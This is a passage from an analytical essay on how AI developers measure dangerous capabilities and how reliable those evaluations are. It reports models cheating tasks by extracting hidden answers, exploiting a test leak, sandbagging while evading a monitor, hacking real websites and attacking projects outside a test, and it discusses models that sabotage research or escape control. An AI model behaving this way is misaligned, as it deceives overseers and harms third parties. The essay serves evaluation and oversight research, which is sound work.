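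### Measuring the pace of research

Since April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI research has been based on the speed of progress, which in principle replaces opinions about a model with a measurement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the July version of the policy as requiring that AI capabilities be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation plausibly be the cause.

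In August, Anthropic thought it was still below the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, and that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast. The company raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

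*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR based the estimate on months of work with confidential data from inside the company. A threshold of 2 lies well inside the estimated range, so the estimate can't establish whether Anthropic is above or below it.

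Even a precise figure could be disputed. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times its earlier level. Whether that counts depends on how one reads "plausibly". The choice of baseline matters too. AI may already have been speeding up research in 2025, and if so, the increase over the pre-AI pace would be larger than the one METR measured. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't choose among those interpretations for themselves.

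In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Cotra also worked out how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. Capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and on the efficiency of the training methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve at more than twice the old rate, and Cotra allows for anything from two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

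rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power)

If computing power follows its previous trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settled on about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

The two numbers are encouragingly close, but Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain, and the twelve is a self-report of the kind that METR had warned against in the spring. In the February survey, the median employee had reported a gain of 100%, or only a doubling. Some of the difference must come from better models, but it is hard to say how much comes from asking different people a different question.

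METR also has trouble making its tests keep up with models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Expert judgment on novel weapons

For CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic depends heavily on what experts think after working with the model, because testers can't let it design a new pathogen and see how many people it would kill. They can test AI research more directly, by letting a model do some and measuring how fast it goes.

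In its February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced group make such weapons. It still rated the risk "low" "with substantial uncertainty", a worse rating than it gave any of its three other categories of catastrophe. It called this an "inherently uncertain threat model".

Anthropic's Mythos models are considerably more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but concluded that it does not reach CB-2. Most of the evidence came from exercises in which experts and non-experts sought the model's help with a weapons project. The model fell short in strategic judgment, producing expert-level ideas, and giving technical guidance with the right degree of confidence.

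These are sensible things to look for. A specialist can notice a fatal flaw in a fluent plan, which a multiple-choice test would miss. But fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a model would greatly help one specialist in five, depending on their field and how they used it, there is a 51% chance that it would not greatly help any of three specialists chosen at random. With ten specialists, the chance is 11%.

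The automated tests may understate a model's ability by limiting its resources. In one, the model has to work out the rules behind a set of RNA sequences and design new sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model got a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). Outside reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. The test is not saturated, so more resources might well have raised the model's score.

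Based on the public evidence, the reviewers still thought Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to reach CB-2. They were concerned about future models because exercises with experts take a long time and Anthropic appeared to have added no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. If models keep improving at the present rate, the company will have to either delay releases or make the same judgment with less evidence.

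A threshold as demanding as CB-2 also affects the verdict, because honest errors will mostly be findings that a model hasn't crossed it. To reach CB-2, a model must be able to stand in for a rare specialist, and a weakness in any important skill is a reason to say that it can't. Suppose a model has good judgment, good ideas and well-calibrated guidance, and a panel has a 70% chance of recognizing each one. If those chances are independent, the panel will recognize all three only 34% of the time. It would rarely make the opposite mistake of crediting a weak model with all three.

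METR's objection about AI research has the same basis, since ruling out full automation provides little evidence about the dangers that come before it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz similarly worries that CB-2 now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. For example, a model that helped a competent team make fewer mistakes could raise the risk without replacing anyone.

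A demanding threshold does have an advantage, because crossing it would be more informative than OpenAI's blanket High rating in biology. The bias also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A few unimpressed experts might not have been enough to clear a model under the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, but they are enough if the company asks only whether the model probably meets CB-2.

### The August report's written argument

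By August, Anthropic was relying on long written arguments as well as experts. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month covers events up to July 15 and makes its case about misalignment in eight numbered claims. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it acts on reasoning that an informed person would find clearly objectionable. Anthropic was concerned with cases that could lead to catastrophe, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

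The argument sorts misalignment into forms that Anthropic already knows about, unknown forms that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown forms that appear only in certain situations. For each, as Mowshowitz explains, the risk is a product of three factors:

risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition. Mowshowitz objects that nobody knows how to measure the factors, so Anthropic has to argue for each one in words.

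Much of the argument depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. If a model can't hide its actions, the fact that Anthropic hasn't caught it doing anything catastrophic is good evidence that it isn't doing so. According to the report, many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

On these claims alone, the risk would have stayed at "very low". Anthropic raised it to "low" because it had become less certain of its own reasoning, though no test had found that its models had dangerous goals. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites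 in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

That discovery weakens any argument of the form "we would have noticed". Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of serious misalignment was 10% before anyone looked, and that monitoring would have revealed it 95% of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.55%. If monitoring would have revealed it only 70% of the time, the chance falls only to about 3.2%, nearly six times as high. Poor monitoring also raises *u*, because people can't stop harm they don't see coming. If the share of harm that gets through equals the share of cases that monitoring misses, *u* rises from 5% to 30%, and the overall risk becomes 35 times as large, even if nobody observes a new case of misalignment.

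The change of rating is therefore reasonable, and arguably too small. But the February and August ratings are hard to compare directly. The February report assessed mainly Opus 4.6, for a narrower category called sabotage, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The August report assessed Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The broader category and stronger models could each have justified a new rating even without the incidents.

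Mowshowitz accepts "low" as the right overall rating but not all of the reasoning. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, explains why each is unlikely or why it would catch the problem in time, and claims that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that good answers to eight dangers Anthropic chose are little evidence about a ninth it didn't think of. The break-in at Hugging Face looked more like recklessness in pursuit of a task than like any deliberate plot on the list. Still, Mowshowitz thought better of the reports in general afterward, because Anthropic had disclosed a lot of alarming material it could have withheld.

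An argument about overall risk also depends on more premises that can turn out to be false than a determination about a model's ability does. In February, Anthropic counted real-time filters among its main protections against biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, according to the August report, contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with the company's models over eleven months without those filters, and that Anthropic had downgraded one of its February verdicts. Even a perfect test of the models' abilities would not have revealed this gap, because it was in the safeguards.

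### A single scale for all models

Surveys, panels and written arguments are slow and hard for others to repeat. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30, 2026 that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest a much simpler yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The建议 came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

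To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability that it assigned to each word (strictly, each token) before seeing it. If those probabilities are *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*ₙ) ÷ *n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it gives them one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better. Perplexity appeals to developers with saturated tests because it doesn't depend on a list of questions that models can eventually all answer, it gives a continuous score, and calculating it requires no experts. It can keep falling until the model has learned everything predictable about the text.

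Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and a model can get much better at that without getting better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could use it to keep improving its models without exceeding the limit.

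Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 shows that a general measure can miss a large gain in a specific skill. Anthropic tracks its models with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By Mowshowitz's account, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on this index, or about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not try to give it a full range of skills. Under an agreed limit on general ability, the two models might have counted as nearly equal, even though Model 2 was much better at the work that Anthropic's AI research threshold is meant to cover.

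## How can the reliability of an evaluation be assessed?

OpenAI placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement, so it does not consider the model as useful to its researchers as a strong mid-career engineer. OpenAI ran five tests but mentions a threshold for only one when discussing the results. In that test, Astra had to track down 41 real bugs that had come up in the company's research experiments and had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78.05% of them, which OpenAI wrote was below its indicative threshold for High.

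Astra's score could be misleading if, for example, OpenAI used too few bugs, gave Astra too few resources, or chose a task that has little to do with most research. To judge the "below High" determination, we need to know the direction of an error as well as its size. The determination is safer than it looks if the score was too high, but the model might belong in the High tier if the score was too low.

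### Sampling error

A score of 78.05% on 41 tasks means 32 successes. If the bugs resemble a random sample of those that OpenAI's researchers meet, a standard approximation gives the 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.7805 and *n* = 41, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so Astra's true success rate on such bugs could plausibly be between 65% and 91%.

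How much this matters depends on the threshold, which OpenAI doesn't give in its discussion of the result. If the threshold was 80%, one more solved bug would have put Astra over it, but if it was 95%, Astra fell seven bugs short, which is hard to attribute to chance. OpenAI could be 95% confident that Astra was below the threshold only if the threshold was roughly 89% or higher. In an appendix from September 22, OpenAI describes Astra's result on the same test as below the *Critical* threshold. Both descriptions can be true, but a model below Critical can still be High.

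Testing the model on the same 41 bugs many more times would only partly help. This would average out variation between the model's attempts, but it wouldn't correct for the luck of which bugs OpenAI included.

A large number of tasks can also be less informative than it looks. SRE-Bench, the test of working out how a program functions without its source code, has 262 challenges, but its makers derived them from only 19 programs. A model that understands one version of a program will probably do well on the others. If each program has *m* versions and the correlation between results on them is *ρ*, then

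effective number of tasks = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With about 14 versions of each program and a correlation of 0.5, the 262 challenges provide about as much information as 35 independent ones, and the margin of error is 2.7 times what it would be if all 262 were independent. This hardly affects how to interpret Astra's near-perfect score, but it would matter for a model that scored 60%.

Failures also carry statistical uncertainty. Irregular's tests included seven "Elite" challenges, and Astra solved none of them. If its true success rate on such challenges is *p*, the chance of seven failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁷. A model that could solve a third of all Elite challenges would fail all seven about 6% of the time. The chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 35%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on Astra's success rate. Irregular would need 59 failures in a row to lower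 that limit to 5%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent draws from a larger pool of challenges. If one obstacle, such as a missing tool, blocked all seven attempts, the failures would be even weaker evidence of low ability.

Chance affects comparisons between models just as much. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute had two models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, ten times each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed it seven times and GPT-5.5 twice. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time. The institute gave margins for another set of tasks, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6%. The ranges overlap, and the first extends to 104.8%, a sign that the usual approximation is inaccurate near the top of the scale.

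Saturation makes sampling error worse. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so a handful of results determined the estimate.

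Sampling error is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, but its effect on a risk-tier determination depends on the decision rule. A developer that must show a model is below the threshold should compare the upper end of the score's margin of error with the threshold. A developer that compares only the central score will clear a model whose true score is exactly at the threshold about half the time.

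### Elicitation

Weak elicitation lowers a model's score, which makes a lower risk tier more likely. The most useful check is to plot the score against the computing budget. If the curve has flattened by the end of the test, more computing power would probably add little. If it is still rising, an attacker with more money would do better than the testers.

OpenAI draws such curves for several of its cybersecurity tests. On ExploitGym, it found that GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both produced about the same amount of text, but GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum by producing substantially more. On SEC-Bench Pro, the two were roughly level at similar budgets, but GPT-5.6 Sol went on to produce more text and finished well ahead. A tester with a small budget would therefore have ranked the models differently from one with a large budget. The large budget is the right one for assessing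 the worst a model could do.

PostTrainBench Lite was more restrictive than some of the other self-improvement tests. A model has five hours to improve a smaller model by training it further on a single graphics processor, while the full version allows ten. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra would have done with the extra time, which leaves some doubt about a verdict of "below High".

OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning setting. In an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card, it said it does this "to get an upper bound of capabilities". A month later, in the Astra card, it called its results a lower bound. The later description is accurate, because OpenAI lists further training, longer runs and different scaffolding among the things that could bring out more capability.

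SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside a candidate for release, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. This largely rules out refusals as the reason for a low score, though a lack of good tools may still be one. Training a copy of the model on the task would be a more demanding check, and a realistic one for any threat model in which an attacker steals the weights.

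The human side of a comparison needs equal care. Giving people more time or better equipment makes the model look worse, and outside reviewers suspected that this happened in the RNA test Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1. Counting only some human attempts can have a similar effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that METR bases the length of a task on the people who completed it and ignores those who failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for the failures raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's usual method may understate what models can do.

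### Contamination and leaks

If a model was trained on the answers, its score is too high, which pushes the verdict towards a higher tier. The standard check is to write new tasks, as OpenAI did when it suspected contamination in ExploitBench. But the new tasks may be harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorized anything. A model whose training ended before either set was published can serve as a control. If its score falls just as far, the new tasks are harder, but if only the newer model's score falls, contamination is the more likely explanation.

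New tasks can't protect against a leak in the test itself. OpenAI found such a leak in a protein-binding test that it used for the Critical tier in biology and has now retired. The test covered 43 protein targets. In each problem, the model received five similar candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind the target, and had to identify the binders. OpenAI withheld the number of binders, but an environment variable (a named setting on the computer system running the test) had an identifier that included "single_true". Some interim versions of OpenAI's models noticed it and inferred that there was only one binder.

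The leak made a correct guess much more likely. Suppose a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right set of candidates. Five candidates form 31 possible non-empty sets, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. Once the leak reveals that there is exactly one binder, a guess is right 20% of the time without any knowledge of biology, compared with OpenAI's indicative threshold of 30%.

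OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. The scores alone would not have revealed it, since an unexpected 15% could equally reflect real progress. Reading transcripts takes a lot of work, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, so the leak clearly did not help them. Picking one candidate at random every time would give the right answer on about a fifth of the problems, so Astra must have been doing something systematically wrong, perhaps naming several candidates or none. OpenAI doesn't explain the score, and it is poor evidence that Astra lacks the skill. The leak doesn't change the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can only have raised that model's score, which was still far below 30%. OpenAI was still using the test in June 2026, for GPT-Rosalind 5.5.

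### Broken tasks, cheating and grading

Some evaluations include tasks that no model could solve under the test conditions. OpenAI replaced an earlier self-improvement test called OPQA after a review found such tasks in it. These tasks lower every model's score and limit the highest score a model can get. The simple but expensive remedy is to have someone solve each task in the same environment that the model will use.

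A faulty grader can have the same effect. The public grader for SEC-Bench Pro could not always trace a crash to the flaw that caused it, which limited the scores models could reach. OpenAI added an AI agent that audits each solution and checks whether repairing the relevant files stops the attack from working. OpenAI also told the benchmark's maintainer about the problem.

Cheating is harder to handle because it is unclear how to score a task when the model cheats. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

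| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model took a shortcut. This may understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to complete the task without the shortcut. Counting these runs as successes overstates its ability, because they show only that the model can find shortcuts. METR considered none of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task avoids this scoring problem, although a capable model may find another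 loophole.

Where answers call for judgment, two graders should mark the same sample independently. The raw rate of agreement can flatter them. Two graders who each pass 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 84% of answers, *κ* is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

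Random grading mistakes can also skew scores rather than cancel out. If a grader fails 10% of good answers and passes 10% of bad ones, a model with a true success rate of 90% will score 82%, while one with a true rate of 10% will score 18%. Errors of this kind pull scores towards the middle, which makes a strong model more likely to miss a high threshold and a weak model more likely to reach a low one.

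Automated graders disagree too. In a test of whether one model could spot another acting without the user's permission, OpenAI's staff reviewed the apparent misses by hand. Most were mismatches between the two automated graders, which sometimes identified different file operations as the one that had needed permission.

### Whether the proxy predicts the real thing

A test can have thousands of fresh, well-graded tasks and still measure the wrong ability. OpenAI retired a DNA-design test partly for this reason. Models had to design sequences that bind certain proteins, but the designs were scored using another AI model's predictions of binding. A model could therefore improve its score by learning the predictor's mistakes, even if its designs didn't bind better in a laboratory.

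The self-improvement tests have a different weakness, which is that they score tasks with clear answers, such as fixing a bug, while much of a researcher's work has none. METR's November update on model capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this pattern holds inside OpenAI, a debugging score overstates how close a model is to replacing an engineer's judgment, which would support the "below High" verdict.

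Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark results and performance at work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are very rough, because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, which may account for part of the gap, and the companies may define a successful task differently. Even a much smaller gap would matter to anyone who uses benchmarks to forecast performance at work.

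The direct way to validate a proxy is to check whether it predicts the outcome that matters. OpenAI has done something like this for health, where it recommends a newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, over the original partly because gains on it have better predicted gains on other tests that OpenAI kept separate. It reports no similar check for the biological tests behind the High tier. Those tests would need to predict uplift in a laboratory, and the largest laboratory trial so far found much less benefit than written tests would suggest.

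Such a check would require several models, each with a test score and a measured uplift. Four models would usually be too few, because the correlation between score and uplift would have to be at least 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten models, 0.63 would be enough. But almost every measure of AI models has risen over time, so even a test unrelated to laboratory work could correlate with uplift. Researchers would learn more by comparing models that were released within a few months of each other but score very differently on the proxy test.

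Developers could also validate the questions on people by checking whether novices who score higher on a troubleshooting test go on to do better in the laboratory. If they don't, developers should be wary of reading much into a model's score on the same questions. This check would add little cost to a laboratory trial that is already recruiting novices.

Real incidents provide a rougher check. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity largely because of a test called VulnLMP. The model spent several days searching for flaws in widely used, hardened software, but it produced no working exploit of critical severity against a standard configuration. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was the model's judgment about which leads to pursue. Agents running the model took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. This doesn't refute OpenAI's conclusion, since the targets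 there may have been less hardened, but it illustrates how a test that uses only the hardest targets can be a sound guide to the Critical threshold and still poorly predict the damage a model might do elsewhere.

### Behaviour under test

Most of these checks assume that the model isn't sandbagging, which would push the verdict towards a lower tier.

To test whether Astra could sandbag, OpenAI told it to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, with three attempts at each. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop larger than the sampling margin on the debugging test. OpenAI then used an automated monitor to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The company concluded that it probably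 could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

This result concerns what Astra can do when told to, and is not evidence that the model sandbags on its own. Testers can check whether a model is inclined to sandbag by asking it the same questions with and without a reason to fail. Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, and the model's accuracy did not drop. But in another of Apollo's sandbagging tests, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands the situation may pass such a test by accident.

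Evaluators can also check a low score by giving the model a small amount of training on similar questions. If the score then rises sharply, the model probably already had the ability. It may have been deliberately underperforming, or the original test may have failed to elicit the ability. The distinction matters little for the risk-tier determination, which should use the higher score in either case.

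A related problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most in tests of conduct, where a model may behave better than in ordinary use and make the risk look smaller. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo therefore thinks the low rates of misbehaviour it saw over three days of testing are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. These percentages are hard to compare across reports; in Apollo's tests for the GPT-5.6 card, a version of GPT-5.5 had a rate of 43%.

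Evaluators can partly correct for a model's awareness of being tested by repeating the analysis on only the samples in which the model showed no such awareness. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra, a reduction of 53%. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed signs of awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so visible awareness doesn't explain Astra's better record. This method can't detect awareness that a model never puts into words, and a falling rate of visible awareness could mean either that models notice tests less often or that they mention it less.

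### Repeating the test

A second team can rerun a test, reanalyse the data or build a new test of the same ability, and each method catches different mistakes. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran SecureBio's virology test on Astra. SecureBio got 57.8% on a pre-release version of the model, and OpenAI's figures give roughly 60% when refused questions are excluded. Such close agreement makes a serious error in either team's setup unlikely, but it doesn't show that the questions are good, because both teams used the same ones.

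Published evaluation results can contain setup errors. OpenAI corrected the Astra model's scores on its health tests nineteen days after releasing the model's card, because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration.

Scores can also change without any obvious mistake. According to the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of Irregular's 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or 10%. According to the Astra card, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. OpenAI doesn't explain the rise. Irregular may have added easier challenges, allowed more attempts or become better at eliciting the model's ability. Comparing Astra's September FrontierCyber score with GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier one would therefore exaggerate the progress between the two models. On Irregular's test of long attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average barely moved, from 28% to 27%.

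Reanalysing an evaluation's data requires no access to the model. When ErnestScribbler reworked METR's data, the estimated doubling time for time horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less stable. A systematic error in the human completion times as large as the typical difference between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence about the pace of progress than about whether a model has passed a given threshold, which is what a tier determination depends on. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check it.

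A second team may also accept the conclusion and dispute the threshold, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of automated research.

### What a report should disclose

Outsiders can make few of these checks unless the developer publishes enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under this standard, a developer states what result would rule a capability in or out, how many questions the test has, and how the developer graded the answers. It also reports the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and describes the people whose scores it uses for comparison.

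Some of the requirements concern the decision based on the evaluation. Developers should say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they wrote this down in advance. They should also disclose how long they had to interpret the results before release, what they expect from models in the near future, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If publishing a detail would help an attacker, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

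This standard's creators think it would extend easily to self-improvement, and OpenAI's account of the debugging test would only partly meet it. OpenAI gives the number of bugs, the score and roughly how long people took, but its discussion of the result omits the threshold's value, the margin of error, the number of runs and the grading method. Yet elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI reports 95% intervals for its tests of whether Astra resists attempts to get around its refusals. On cybersecurity prompts, for instance, Astra resisted 91.5% of the time, with an interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. Such intervals would be even more useful for the scores that decide a tier.

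McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard assesses how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer could meet every requirement with a proxy that has no predictive value. But the standard would make that weakness easier to see. The researchers also found that companies often omit basic details of their methods, or alter a public benchmark without clearly explaining the changes.

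The last column of the table rests mainly on OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra.

| Error | Check | Direction of bias | Do system cards usually report the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks, or closely related ones | Margin of error based on the effective number of tasks | Either way | Rarely for the tests that decide a tier |
| Weak elicitation | Score against computing budget; helpful-only or further-trained version | Down | Often for budgets and helpful-only versions, rarely for further training |
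| Unequal conditions for people and models | Same time and tools; count failed human attempts | Either way | In part |
| Contamination | Fresh or private tasks, with an older model as a control | Up | Often for fresh tasks, rarely for the control |
| Leaks in the test | Reading transcripts | Up | Sometimes, after a problem has come to light |
| Impossible tasks | A person solves each task in the same environment | Down | Sometimes, when retiring a test |
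| Cheating | Reading transcripts; scores under several marking rules | Up if counted as success, down if counted as failure | Sometimes, mostly through outside testers |
| Grading mistakes | Independent second grader; Cohen's kappa | Usually towards the middle of the scale | Rarely |
| Poor proxy | Comparing scores with uplift in real tasks | Either way | Rarely |
| Sandbagging | Same questions with and without a reason to fail; further training | Down | Increasingly, but rarely for the tests that decide a tier |
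| Evaluation awareness | Repeating the analysis on samples without visible awareness | Makes conduct look safer | Increasingly |
| Setup errors | Rerun by a second team | Either way | For some biology tests |

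## Who outside the company can check a determination?

Readers could not have learned from Anthropic's February Risk Report alone that one of the 16 employees surveyed never answered the main question. METR learned this from Anthropic in private correspondence. Testing Opus 4.6 without access to the survey records would not have revealed the mistake either, but it might have revealed abilities that the employees had overlooked.

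Outsiders can test a model before release and find that it does more than the developer thought. They can review the developer's argument with access to unpublished evidence and find that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. They can also read what the developer publishes and find that the developer has contradicted itself or broken its own rules. The developer usually decides how much testers and reviewers see and how long they have access.

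### Testing before release

OpenAI gave SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute access to Astra for testing. The institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before deployment. Such agreements let the government learn about a model early, but the public learns what the evaluations found only if someone publishes the results.

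Outside testers are useful partly because they bring their own tests. SecureBio tested whether Astra could help someone evade DNA order screening, a risk that none of OpenAI's current biology tests covers. Astra's helpful-only version scored about the same as its predecessor overall (0.728 against 0.726), but one of its responses was the first SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both marking criteria. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the efficiency and reliability of the plan in that response, so it is unclear whether the plan would work in practice.

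Time is the most obvious limit on outside checks. Apollo had three days with Astra, and only two of them included high-volume access with visible reasoning. The UK institute also had too little time to finish testing how easily overseers can monitor Astra when it works as an agent, which left the institute less sure how Astra might get around monitoring in practice. In another of the institute's tests, a simulation of difficult hacking exercises, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Astra often identified the setting as possibly simulated. When OpenAI released the model, the institute was still studying how much this mattered.

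Short access periods become a bigger problem as models take on longer tasks. In OpenAI's own browser trial, Astra worked for 41 hours in total before it broke into the official release. A tester with three days of access could complete only one attempt of that length. Running many attempts in parallel would help if the developer supplied the computing power and the tester had enough experts to check the results.

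Testers' findings also depend on which version of the model they receive. Apollo tested what OpenAI describes as a near-final, representative version of Astra, and SecureBio tested several pre-release versions. The results may no longer apply if the developer trains the model further or changes its tools. SecureBio did at least receive a helpful-only version, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol.

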